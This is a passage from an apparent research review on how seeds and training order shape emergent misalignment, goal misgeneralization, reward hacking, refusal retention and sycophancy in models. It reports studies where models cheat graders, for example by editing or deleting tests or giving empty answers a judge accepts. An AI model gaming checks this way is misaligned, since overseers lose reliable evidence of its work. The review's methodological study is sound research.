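Differences in the data can also be mistaken for a lasting effect of earlier training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. If the model ended up less misaligned after the second risky phase than after the first, the safe phase would have had a lasting effect.

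The model became misaligned in the first phase, but training on only 40 examples of safe advice made it behave well again. It then stayed aligned even when Rao and colleagues resumed training on the risky advice. At first, this looked like strong hysteresis, with a short period of safe training preventing the model from becoming misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the dataset to give both kinds of answer similar lengths, the second risky phase made the model misaligned again. The apparent protection had therefore come largely from the difference in length, not from the order of training. The first phase still caused misalignment, so response length does not account for emergent misalignment itself.

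The study did not repeat training with different seeds, so it can't show how much the outcome of such a cycle varies between runs. Its test is also small, with only eight questions and 50 answers to each. But the study is a useful warning for any experiment that changes the order of training. The material in each phase should match in length and format as well as topic. Otherwise, changing the order may also change which superficial features the model learned last.

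### Which claims of large seed variance survive

For data with a strong effect, the evidence is against the strongest claim, that the seed decides whether a model becomes misaligned, at least in the models tested so far. For insecure code, the seed could still decide this in models where the average effect is small, but the three models with inconsistent results do not establish that it does. Their results are also compatible with equal effects in both runs, or with one run being slightly ahead when training stopped.

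A more modest claim is that the seed changes how misaligned a model becomes. The best evidence for this is DeepSeek-V3.1, where the effect was +3.06 with one seed and +4.42 with the other. Its p-values show only that both effects are well above zero, so we don't know how noisy the difference between them is. Even if all the variation between seeds were real, the choice of model would matter more. Across the eleven models in Schreiber and Goldstein's table, the model accounts for about 84% of the variance in the effect, while the seed and measurement noise together account for 16%. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, which has by far the largest effect, the model's share is still about 72%.

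The evidence that runs differ in the form of their misalignment is stronger, but mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues' runs differed on short sets of questions but agreed on long ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates can have different profiles across eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It used only one run per combination of model and dataset, so the differences could come from the model, the data or chance in training. Comparing several seeds of the same combination on those eight behaviours would test the claim directly.

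All of these experiments started each set of replicate runs from the same finished model, so they measure only the effect of the fine-tuning seed. Wang and colleagues and Nadaf suggest that misalignment draws on a persona the model already contains. If so, it is unsurprising that runs from the same starting point agree. The persona might still vary between pretraining runs. A new pretraining run changed the refusal profile far more than a new post-training seed did, and the same could be true of misalignment.

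## Goals learned by reinforcement learning agents across seeds

Two reinforcement learning agents can earn the same reward in training and still pursue different goals in a new environment, even if their runs differed only in seed. The best evidence comes from small maze-solving networks, which researchers can train by the hundred. Language models sometimes differ between seeds in whether they learn to cheat a grader, but most per-seed results come from ten runs or fewer.

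### How a test can separate two goals

An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it stays capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has instead lost its capability. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first demonstrated goal misgeneralization experimentally. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a stricter definition, which requires that the agent can still achieve the intended goal in the new environment. They write that the goal an agent learns depends partly on chance, such as its random initial weights.

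Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Fetching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, so the researchers could not tell from the training score which goal an agent had learned. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. To estimate how often an agent that ignores the coin would still bump into it, they measured how often agents hit an invisible coin. The agents hit the visible coin more often than the invisible one, so they did not ignore it entirely.

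A test like this can tell apart only the goals it was designed to tell apart. The result fits both "run to the right" and "run to the wall at the end". To distinguish these two, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "run to the right".

In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. They say their results were consistent across multiple seeds, but don't report the number of seeds or the spread. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, so a large replicate study would have taken a lot of compute.

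### A hundred agents per condition

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, made such a study practical by simplifying the maze. They also found that, in the original version, the software shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent may therefore sometimes have chosen the gem only because it could not see the line.

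In the new version, every maze was a 5×5 grid without dead ends, and the objects had pure colours. Training took 40 GPU-minutes instead of 40 GPU-hours. For each condition, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes.

Each point on the plot represents one agent. Its height shows how often the agent reached one object before the other, and its horizontal position shows the average number of steps the agent took to reach either. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one about 96. Two agents that both take 4 steps but choose opposite objects have different goals. An agent that takes 90 steps has mostly lost its ability to navigate, so its choices are weak evidence of its goal. The average can be misleading when an agent solves most mazes and gets stuck in a few, but this was rare.

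An agent that fully prefers one object may still step on the other first because it is on the way. To measure how often this happens, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of mazes. They therefore treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as full preference for it, 50% as no preference, and 20% as full preference for the other object. A few agents went above 80%, perhaps because they avoided the other object as if it were a wall.

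With 1,000 mazes per agent, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so nearly all of a wide spread between agents must come from training. The width of the spread depended on the test. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents trained on a yellow line the original choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. A researcher who ran only the red-line test on a few seeds could have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

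### The colour channel explanation

A colour image consists of three grids of brightness values, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the test objects therefore look like this in each channel:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
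| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and the reward favours neither. When an agent that uses only the green channel has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it cannot detect the line, so it will go to the gem and seem to prioritise colour over shape. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, both objects look equally bright to the same agent, and it can only tell them apart by shape. If it goes to the line, it seems to prioritise shape over colour. An agent that uses only the red channel would show the opposite pattern.

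To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The more an agent preferred the green line, the more it tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. In a linear fit, preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variance in the choice between the gem and the red line (R-squared = 0.56).

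The remaining 44% is far too much to be sampling noise. Some of it could come from a nonlinear relationship, but some agents clearly did something else. One preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to look for both the shape and the colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one color channel, so the agents had no choice of channel. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly, and the researchers say they cannot explain why. The choice of channel is probably an important cause of the differences between seeds, but it can't be the only one.

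### One-of-a-kind agents

To look for rarer outcomes, the researchers trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and found several agents that behaved like no other:

- Agent 439 was the only one to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.
- Agent 2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were visible in only one channel each.
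- Agent 9510 lost much of its ability when the maze contained two white lines.

Only agent 439 is clearly a capable agent with an unusual goal. The other two mainly lose capability under particular conditions.

Searching for outliers after the fact creates a multiple-comparisons problem. Each agent had 22 scores (a preference and an average episode length for each pair), so the search covered 11,264 numbers as well as combinations of them. Every score has a highest and a lowest agent, so 44 agents could look unusual even if all the scores varied smoothly.

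Across the 5,632 preference scores, the largest error from sampling noise alone should be about 6 percentage points, which is much too small to reverse a strong preference but could easily produce a weak pattern. For example, one agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, with all three preferences within 5 points of an even split. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rightly describe this cycle as almost certainly a statistical artefact.

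The remedy is to write down what is unusual about an agent and then test whether it recurs on new mazes, which the study does not report doing. When there are few trials, a retest can overturn the conclusion. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms, one trained policy looked better than its replicate because it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the replicate in 3. Six days later, the same policy succeeded in 2 of 10.

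A successful retest would confirm that this agent has the behaviour, but it would not show how often training produces it. One case in 512 is compatible with any rate from 0.005% to 1.1%, and even this range assumes that the researchers chose the behaviour before looking at the results. A fair estimate would require a new batch of agents and a definition of the behaviour fixed in advance.

### Initial weights or training mazes?

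In these experiments, the seed determined both the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. An agent might come to rely on the green channel because its initial weights happened to respond more to green, or because the line stood out better in green in its early mazes. The split on black backgrounds shows that agents can differ without background textures, but the mazes still varied in layout and goal position.

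Crossing 10 sets of initial weights with 10 sets of mazes would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the mazes. This would take 100 runs, or about 67 GPU-hours, the same as one of the existing conditions. Two agents trained on the same mazes would still gather different experience.

### When few training levels separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which only a small share α of levels distinguishes the intended goal from a substitute. If the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute loses at most α in average return. With one distinguishing level in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.001, so ordinary training favors the intended goal only weakly.

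Their remedy uses regret, which is the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the levels that separate the goals, so a method that favors high-regret levels will train on more of them. In a maze where the cheese usually lay in the corner, agents trained the ordinary way reliably went to the cheese only when about 10% of the levels separated the goals. With all the regret-based methods, 1% was enough.

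The study reports averages and standard errors over seeds (eight in the corner maze), not the goal each agent learned. The standard error can hint at whether the agents split into two groups. It would be about 0.19 if half the agents always reached the cheese and half never did, and zero if every agent reached it half the time. Plotting each agent's result would show a split directly.

A further experiment supports the idea that visibility affects the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a maze where cheese and a dish were in the same place in most training levels. They gave the agent one channel showing the cheese and varied the number showing the dish. With extra dish channels, ordinary training produced agents that were much more likely to pursue the dish. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between agents' preferences, because the researchers directly varied the channels.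 With one channel each, neither object has an advantage, so one would most expect the seed to determine the goal in that condition, and its individual results would be especially informative.

### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's goal can also depend on what it learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents in one or two stages, with one goal object per stage, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Agents often still valued features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing the training order could substantially change the final preferences.

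Order mattered less overall than these cases suggest. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. They used only one seed per training sequence, and they made the 96 two-stage agents in their main analysis by copying 12 first-stage agents and training the copies further. The general patterns are based on many combinations of objects, but a difference between two particular sequences could be due to chance in a single run.

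In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents that learn from images therefore share no general preference for either colour or shape.

### Reward hacking across seeds

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the reward is correct but the agent scores poorly on it in a new environment. Both can vary between seeds because training can often reach the same reward in more than one way.

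In reinforcement learning on language models, the seed usually changes less than it does in the mazes. *WinDOM* (2026) trains models to operate graphical interfaces and describes three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint. The seed changed which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order, and the sampling of its answers. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between runs on each of three tests.

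Cheating can vary far more across seeds. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated graders, describes an experiment in which a model was trained on mathematics with ten different seeds, using a judge that marked answers right or wrong. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, which the judge sometimes accepted. This behavior became fixed within about 170 training steps. With only ten runs, the true rate of collapse could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

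In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), by contrast, all five GRPO seeds changed in the same direction. The share of answers the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% on average, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

How common the exploit was before training may explain the contrast. In the five-seed experiment, about 39% of the model's answers were wrong but accepted by the grader before GRPO began, so every run had plenty of examples to reward. If an exploit is rare at first, the outcome may depend on whether the model happens to sample it early. Results from *Countdown-Code* (2026) are consistent with this, since even a trace of cheating in the SFT examples was enough to make some models cheat during later reinforcement learning when they otherwise would not have.

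The comparison between seeds also depends on how researchers count cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled attempts to cheat separately from successes in a coding environment where the model could edit the tests. The held-out data contained 2,478 attempts but only 333 that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. If researchers counted only successes, a run in which the model often tried to cheat and failed would look honest.

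*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compares repeated reinforcement learning runs and finds that models' willingness to admit failure varied far more between runs than their success rate. Even runs that continued from the same partly trained model could diverge. Penalizing differences from a reference model only on failed answers substantially reduced the variation. It also lowered task performance in the 1.5-billion-parameter models but not in the 7-billion-parameter ones.

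This variation makes it hard to compare rewards using one run each. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three seeds with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithful reasoning. On its main behavioural measure, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, and the standard error of that difference is about the same size. With only one run of each, either reward could have looked better, depending on which runs were compared.

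### What maze agents can show about language models

The maze experiments show that changing only the seed can give equally capable agents different goals, and that a test can hide those differences, as the red line did. Neither point depends on the size of the network, and language models can misgeneralize in a similar way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example arithmetic dialogues in which the model had to ask for two unknown values. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher often asked a needless question like "What's 6?" before answering. This was a single model learning from its prompt, so the experiment did not test the effect of seeds.

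How often the maze agents learned each goal is much less likely to generalise to other settings. Real images rarely consist of pure colours, so the choice between channels may matter little outside such mazes. The maze agents also started from random weights, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with knowledge and habits from pretraining. Different seeds may lead to the same goal if those habits strongly favour it. But repeating only the reinforcement learning will miss any variation in habits between pretraining runs, such as the variation seen in refusal profiles.

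Small networks may also vary more than large ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions diverged early in training, then became more alike again in larger models but not in the smallest ones. But models that make similar predictions on ordinary text may still pursue different goals when two goals conflict.

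Researchers can apply the same kind of test to language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put leading models in simple grid environments with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Even without training on the task, the models earned high visible reward while doing poorly on the hidden objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so a replicate study of language models would also need to plot preference against competence.

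## Values, sycophancy and refusal under different training orders

Training order can affect how well a model retains its refusals, and perhaps which values it expresses. But most comparisons of different orders also change something else, such as the amount of training or the method used on the important data. The evidence on sycophancy is the weakest, because the main experiment used only two test items and five seeds.

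### Why the order of two steps matters

Suppose a model takes one training step on batch A and one on batch B. The effect of the order depends on these quantities:

- θ is the vector of the model's weights before either step.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step.
- g_A and g_B are the gradients of the loss on each batch at θ. A gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.
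- H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives at θ. They describe how each gradient changes as the weights move.

A step on A moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. At this new point, the gradient for B is no longer g_B but about g_B − ηH_B g_A. A step on B then gives

θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Taking the steps in the other order gives

θ_BA ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are the same, so they cancel in the difference:

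θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

As a small example, suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0. The loss on A is 2(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the loss on B is ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. At the start, the gradients are g_A = −4 and g_B = 1, and the second derivatives are H_A = 4 and H_B = 1. The learning rate is 0.1.

- With A first, the weight moves to 0.4. The slope of B's loss there is 1.4, so the step on B brings the weight back to 0.26.
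- With B first, the weight moves to −0.1. The slope of A's loss there is −4.4, so the step on A brings the weight to 0.34.

The difference is −0.08, which matches 0.1² × (1 × (−4) − 4 × 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, the difference would be 100 times smaller. The formula is exact here because the second derivatives are constant, but in a neural network it is an approximation that holds for small steps.

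*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) tested the formula on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Sweeney trained two copies of each model for one step on each of two kinds of text, such as code and news, using the opposite order for the second copy. Sweeney then checked whether the difference between the copies pointed in the predicted direction. This correctly identified which copy had seen which text first in 66 of 72 cases, when guessing would get about 36 right. The test requires both copies and the two candidate sources. With only one copy, it did no better than chance for three of the four models.

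In a 4-billion-parameter model, Sweeney gave less weight in training to ten tokens identified with the formula, and the gap in held-out loss between the two training orders shrank by a median of 32%. Doing the same with other, equally common tokens made almost no difference. An average benchmark score could easily miss an effect concentrated in so few tokens. However, the experiment measured loss on ordinary text, not dispositions.

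### Larger order effects with momentum

The effect of training order scales with the square of the learning rate η under plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with optimizers whose updates also depend on earlier gradients. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), Sweeney shows that this dependence generally makes the effect proportional to η instead of η².

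Momentum is the simplest case. Each step follows a running average of recent gradients, so each gradient takes effect gradually. With a typical decay setting of 0.9, a gradient has 10% of its full effect in its first step and the rest over later ones. After 16 steps, the first gradient has had 81% of its effect and the last only 10%. Swapping two batches therefore changes the result even if their gradients do not depend on the weights. Part of this difference comes from where the measurement stops, because the last gradients would have the rest of their effect if training continued.

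Sweeney also fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. Quadrupling the learning rate raised the standard deviation of the loss between shuffles nearly in proportion, from 0.0011 to 0.0042. At the highest learning rate, comparing one shuffle of each mixture would have reversed the ranking given by the averages 44% of the time.

### Recency, exposure and lasting dependence

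Two training orders can lead to different models for three reasons, which the single-weight example can illustrate:

- Recency is the extra influence of whatever the model saw last. The weight ends closer to A's optimum when A comes last. But if both models then train on A and B together at the same learning rate, the gap between them halves with every step. After ten steps, it is less than 0.0001.
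- Total exposure is the amount of training on each kind of material. If one model trains on A, B and then A again, it ends at about 0.56 instead of 0.26. Most of that change comes from the extra step, not from the order.
- Lasting dependence on the path means that the difference survives further identical training. Suppose both models continue on a new loss with valleys at 0 and 1 and a ridge between them at 0.3. The model at 0.26 will roll down to 0 and the model at 0.34 to 1, and more training on that loss will not bring them together.

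Researchers have to judge how much identical training should follow an order swap, because an effect can last through 100 steps and disappear after 10,000.

In *Commutator Memory*, the direct trace of the training order faded quickly. Sweeney trained pairs of models further on the same batches of a third kind of text. Their difference in the original direction fell to a median of 27% of its initial size after four updates and 7% after 16. This looks like a recency effect, though the models may not have become alike, because the difference between them could have moved into other directions.

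### Values under five post-training paths

The choice and order of post-training stages can matter, as can the order of batches. For capabilities, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* that the same distillation stage helped a model after brief SFT but lowered the accuracy of one already trained with reinforcement learning.

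Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this for values. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The questions included 200 that divided people by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. They trained on paraphrases of half the questions in each category, varying the share of answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They used the other half to test whether a preference carried over to new questions.

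The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group's majority, excluding answers that match neither group's majority. If Democrats are the first group and 70% of the training answers come from them, an agreement score of 85% means the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table shows the average amplification on questions covered in training, across three base models and three pairs of groups.

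| Post-training path | Average amplification | Range across models and groups |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 points | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 points | 13.6 to 18.0 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 points | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 points | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 points | −5.7 to 17.6 |

Reversing the order of DPO and GRPO changed the average by 8.5 points, and the path that ended in DPO amplified more in eight of the nine cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the order matters. One explanation they suggest is that DPO makes the model so confident that nearly all the answers it samples during GRPO are the same, which leaves it little to learn from.

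But changing the order also changed whether GRPO or DPO learned from the imbalanced answers, because only the last stage used them and every earlier stage used an even split. In the two-stage paths, which involved no reordering, SFT followed by DPO amplified 7.7 points more than SFT followed by GRPO. That is nearly the whole 8.5-point difference, so most of the apparent effect of order may come from which method was trained on the imbalanced data. Giving every stage the same imbalanced data in both orders would be a fairer test.

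Liu and colleagues repeated all five paths with three seeds, but only for the party questions. They reran every post-training stage from the same base model, varying the shuffling, the initial adapter weights and GRPO's sampling. At a given mixture, the standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds was 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and path. Amplification differed between the two orders by 17.1 points for Llama and 11.5 points for Qwen. Seed variation is unlikely to explain these differences, because the standard deviation of amplification across seeds was at most 3.3 points for either model on either path. For OLMo, the difference was only 4.1 points and the standard deviation was 8.7 points on the path ending in DPO, so the order may have made no difference.

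More seriously, the models may have learned option numbers instead of opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse, the trend usually reversed too, so that models trained on more Democratic answers agreed with Democrats less. A model that had learned an opinion would have chosen the same answer under its new number. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect.

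On questions not covered in training, the agreement score still moved towards the group with more answers in the training set, so the models had learned something that generalized. But the shift was much smaller than on the covered questions, and it levelled off when the imbalance was large.

### Whether later training removes an earlier preference

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a preference persists when later training data contradict it. They used SFT on the party questions to create 11 starting versions of Llama, with agreement scores from 0 to 0.99, and then trained each version on every mixture.

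After a second round of SFT, the models' starting preferences made little difference, and every model reached an even balance when the new data were roughly balanced. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to their starting preferences. Those with strong preferences reached an even balance only when a clear majority of the answers in the data opposed them. The DPO result resembles hysteresis, because models with the same final training data ended up with different preferences.

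The learning rate may explain part of the contrast. It was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO or GRPO, so SFT may have overwritten the earlier preference just because it took larger steps. Longer training with DPO would show whether the preference is persistent or only slow to change. GRPO cannot change the preference of a model that always samples the same answer, however long it trains.

Some models never reached an even balance with any of the final mixtures. The table shows how many of the 11 starting points failed for each model.

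| Base model | SFT, DPO, GRPO | SFT, GRPO, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 | 0 |

The order mattered greatly for OLMo but not consistently across models. With either DPO or GRPO alone after SFT, at most two starting points failed for Qwen or OLMo. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining DPO and GRPO makes a preference harder to remove. But in this experiment, every stage before the last used the original mixture, so the three-stage models had two stages of training on the original preference, compared with one for the two-stage models. This greater exposure could explain the result.

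Models with similar preferences also reacted differently to pressure, a difference that an agreement score would not have shown. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among two-stage Llama models that ended up favouring Democrats, those that had been neutral after SFT switched on 39% of questions. Those that had favoured Democrats from the start switched on 14%, and those that had first favoured Republicans switched on 2%.

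Neutral models were also easier to sway in Qwen and OLMo. But all 297 models tested for each base model descended from three SFT runs, one for each starting preference, so chance in a single run could have affected a whole group. The groups also differed in their final training data and in the exact strength of their preferences.

### Refusal after different final pretraining data

Lu and colleagues provide better evidence of an order effect. They trained six branches that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, the branches performed almost equally on refusal, instruction following and capability. The branch that ended with web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests, and the one that ended with safety text refused 88.2%.

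All the branches then went through the same DPO, which trained them to be helpful and did not target safety. The web branch lost 32.2 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 24.0. Across three post-training seeds, this 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9. The two branches' weights moved by nearly the same amount during DPO, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety branch kept more of its refusals.

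To test whether timing matters, Lu and colleagues trained two more models on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points the models' refusal fell during DPO, measured on three sets of harmful requests. Some rows come from separate evaluations, so small differences mean little.

| Last pretraining data before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
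| No additional text | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, one pass | 7.9 | 30.1 | 35.3 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

When two models were trained on the same two texts in opposite orders, refusal fell by an average of 15 points less in the model trained on the safety text last, so total exposure cannot explain the difference. A single pass of 219 million tokens of safety text gave nearly the same protection as the full 500 million, so the amount seems to matter little within this range.

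Recency explains much of the effect. The protection disappeared when 500 million tokens of web text followed the safety text. It survived an ordinary SFT stage, so it is lasting in that practical sense, but the stage had only 100,000 examples.

### Whether chance in pretraining could explain the result

The standard deviation of 0.9 points covers only post-training seeds, because Lu and colleagues did not report repeating the pretraining of any branch. Chance variation in pretraining could matter, since it affected refusal in Chang and colleagues' study. But the branches share their first 49 billion tokens of pretraining, so any pretraining differences between them must have arisen after that.

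The order-swap models provide a partial check, because they went through separate final training. On XSTest, the two models that ended with 500 million tokens of safety text lost 35.7 and 34.8 points, while the two that ended with web text lost 51.9 and 50.7. The gap between the pairs is far larger than the difference within either, so chance is unlikely to explain it. On BeaverTails, the two models that ended with web text differed by 11 points, so the safety branch's 5-point advantage over the web branch could easily be due to chance.

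After DPO, the branch whose pretraining ended with synthetic textbooks did not differ significantly in refusal from the safety branch (p = 0.59), although the textbooks had nothing to do with safety. With only one pretraining run on the textbooks, we can't tell whether this result came from the text or from chance.

Pythia, a different family of models, showed the same pattern. Refusal fell by 25.3 points in the web version and by 10.5 in the safety version. Because Pythia had its own base run, this result is more informative than additional post-training seeds on the original branches would be.

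### Reinforcement learning and the limits of the protection

The protection also appeared with GRPO, not just DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, reaching about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points, though with three seeds the 95% interval for the difference between them just includes zero. Both experiments reused the same two pretrained branches, so they support the claim that the effect extends to reinforcement learning but do not make it any less likely that the effect arose by chance in pretraining.

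The effect also shrank when the model had already trained on more data. With the same 500 million tokens of safety text, the protection was 9.1 points when the fork came after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. Adding a little safety text at the end of a very long pretraining run is therefore unlikely to give the same benefit as adding it earlier.

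The safety branch kept more refusals but was no better at recognizing harm. It also refused more harmless requests that look dangerous, and the branches' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a classifier. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse.

### Sycophancy across seeds

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) measured how several behaviours changed with the DPO setting β, training three 7-billion-parameter base models for 200 steps at each setting. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences. In the standard derivation of DPO, however, a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference, so a high-β phase does not necessarily apply more of that pressure.

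Two test items measured sycophancy, one about a flat earth and one about false mathematics. The score is the log-probability per token of the correct response minus that of the incorrect one, so a positive score means the model favours the correct response. The scores contain no sampling noise, but they do not measure how often a model would flatter a user in conversation.

At β = 0.006, the variance in scores across five seeds was 0.783 for Mistral-7B and 0.0003 for LLaMA-2-7B (standard deviations of about 0.88 and 0.02). Even with five seeds, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The same recipe can therefore give nearly identical scores across seeds in one model and widely varying scores in another.

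A standard deviation of 0.88 is large enough to change whether Mistral favours the true or the false response. In the main series of runs, its score was +0.82 at β = 0.004, −0.70 at 0.006 and +1.29 at 0.008. Differences this large could come from β or from the seed. Pollanen found that the variance of the logic scores peaked at 0.006, so Mistral may be less sensitive to the seed at other settings.

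In Mistral, scores on the two test items also had a correlation of −0.50 across the settings, so runs that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. The average of the two is therefore a poor measure of a stable disposition to flatter, and it would take dozens of varied prompts to tell whether the seed affects sycophancy in general.

### The test for hysteresis

To test for hysteresis, Pollanen compared two training paths that ended at the same setting. One was 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the other was 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01. The table shows the average scores over five paired seeds.

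| Behaviour | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Formatting | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The sycophancy result was not significant, but this does not show there was no effect. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 2.3 to a rise of about 0.3, so a large increase in sycophancy is still possible. Pollanen reports that the change went in the same direction in all five seeds, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

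The more important problem is that the second path had twice as many training steps. More DPO of any kind might have lowered the scores. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the effect of extra training from that of the earlier setting. Without it, even the significant results for logic and formatting are not clear evidence of hysteresis.

The seed again made a large difference. The average sycophancy score for 200 steps at β = 0.01 was −0.75, but the single Mistral run at that setting in the main series scored +1.25. A researcher with only that run would have concluded that the model resists false claims.

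*Capability Traps in DPO*, which appears to be a later version of this work presented at ICML 2026, reports lasting damage to mathematics and formatting after brief, aggressive training. Its summary does not mention a lasting effect on sycophancy.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used much broader tests of sycophancy but no replicate runs. They tested published checkpoints from the end of each training stage for three open model families. The benchmarks measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with the user's stated opinions, or flatters the user when giving personal advice. The table shows the results for Olmo 3.

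| Kind of sycophancy | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flattery in personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

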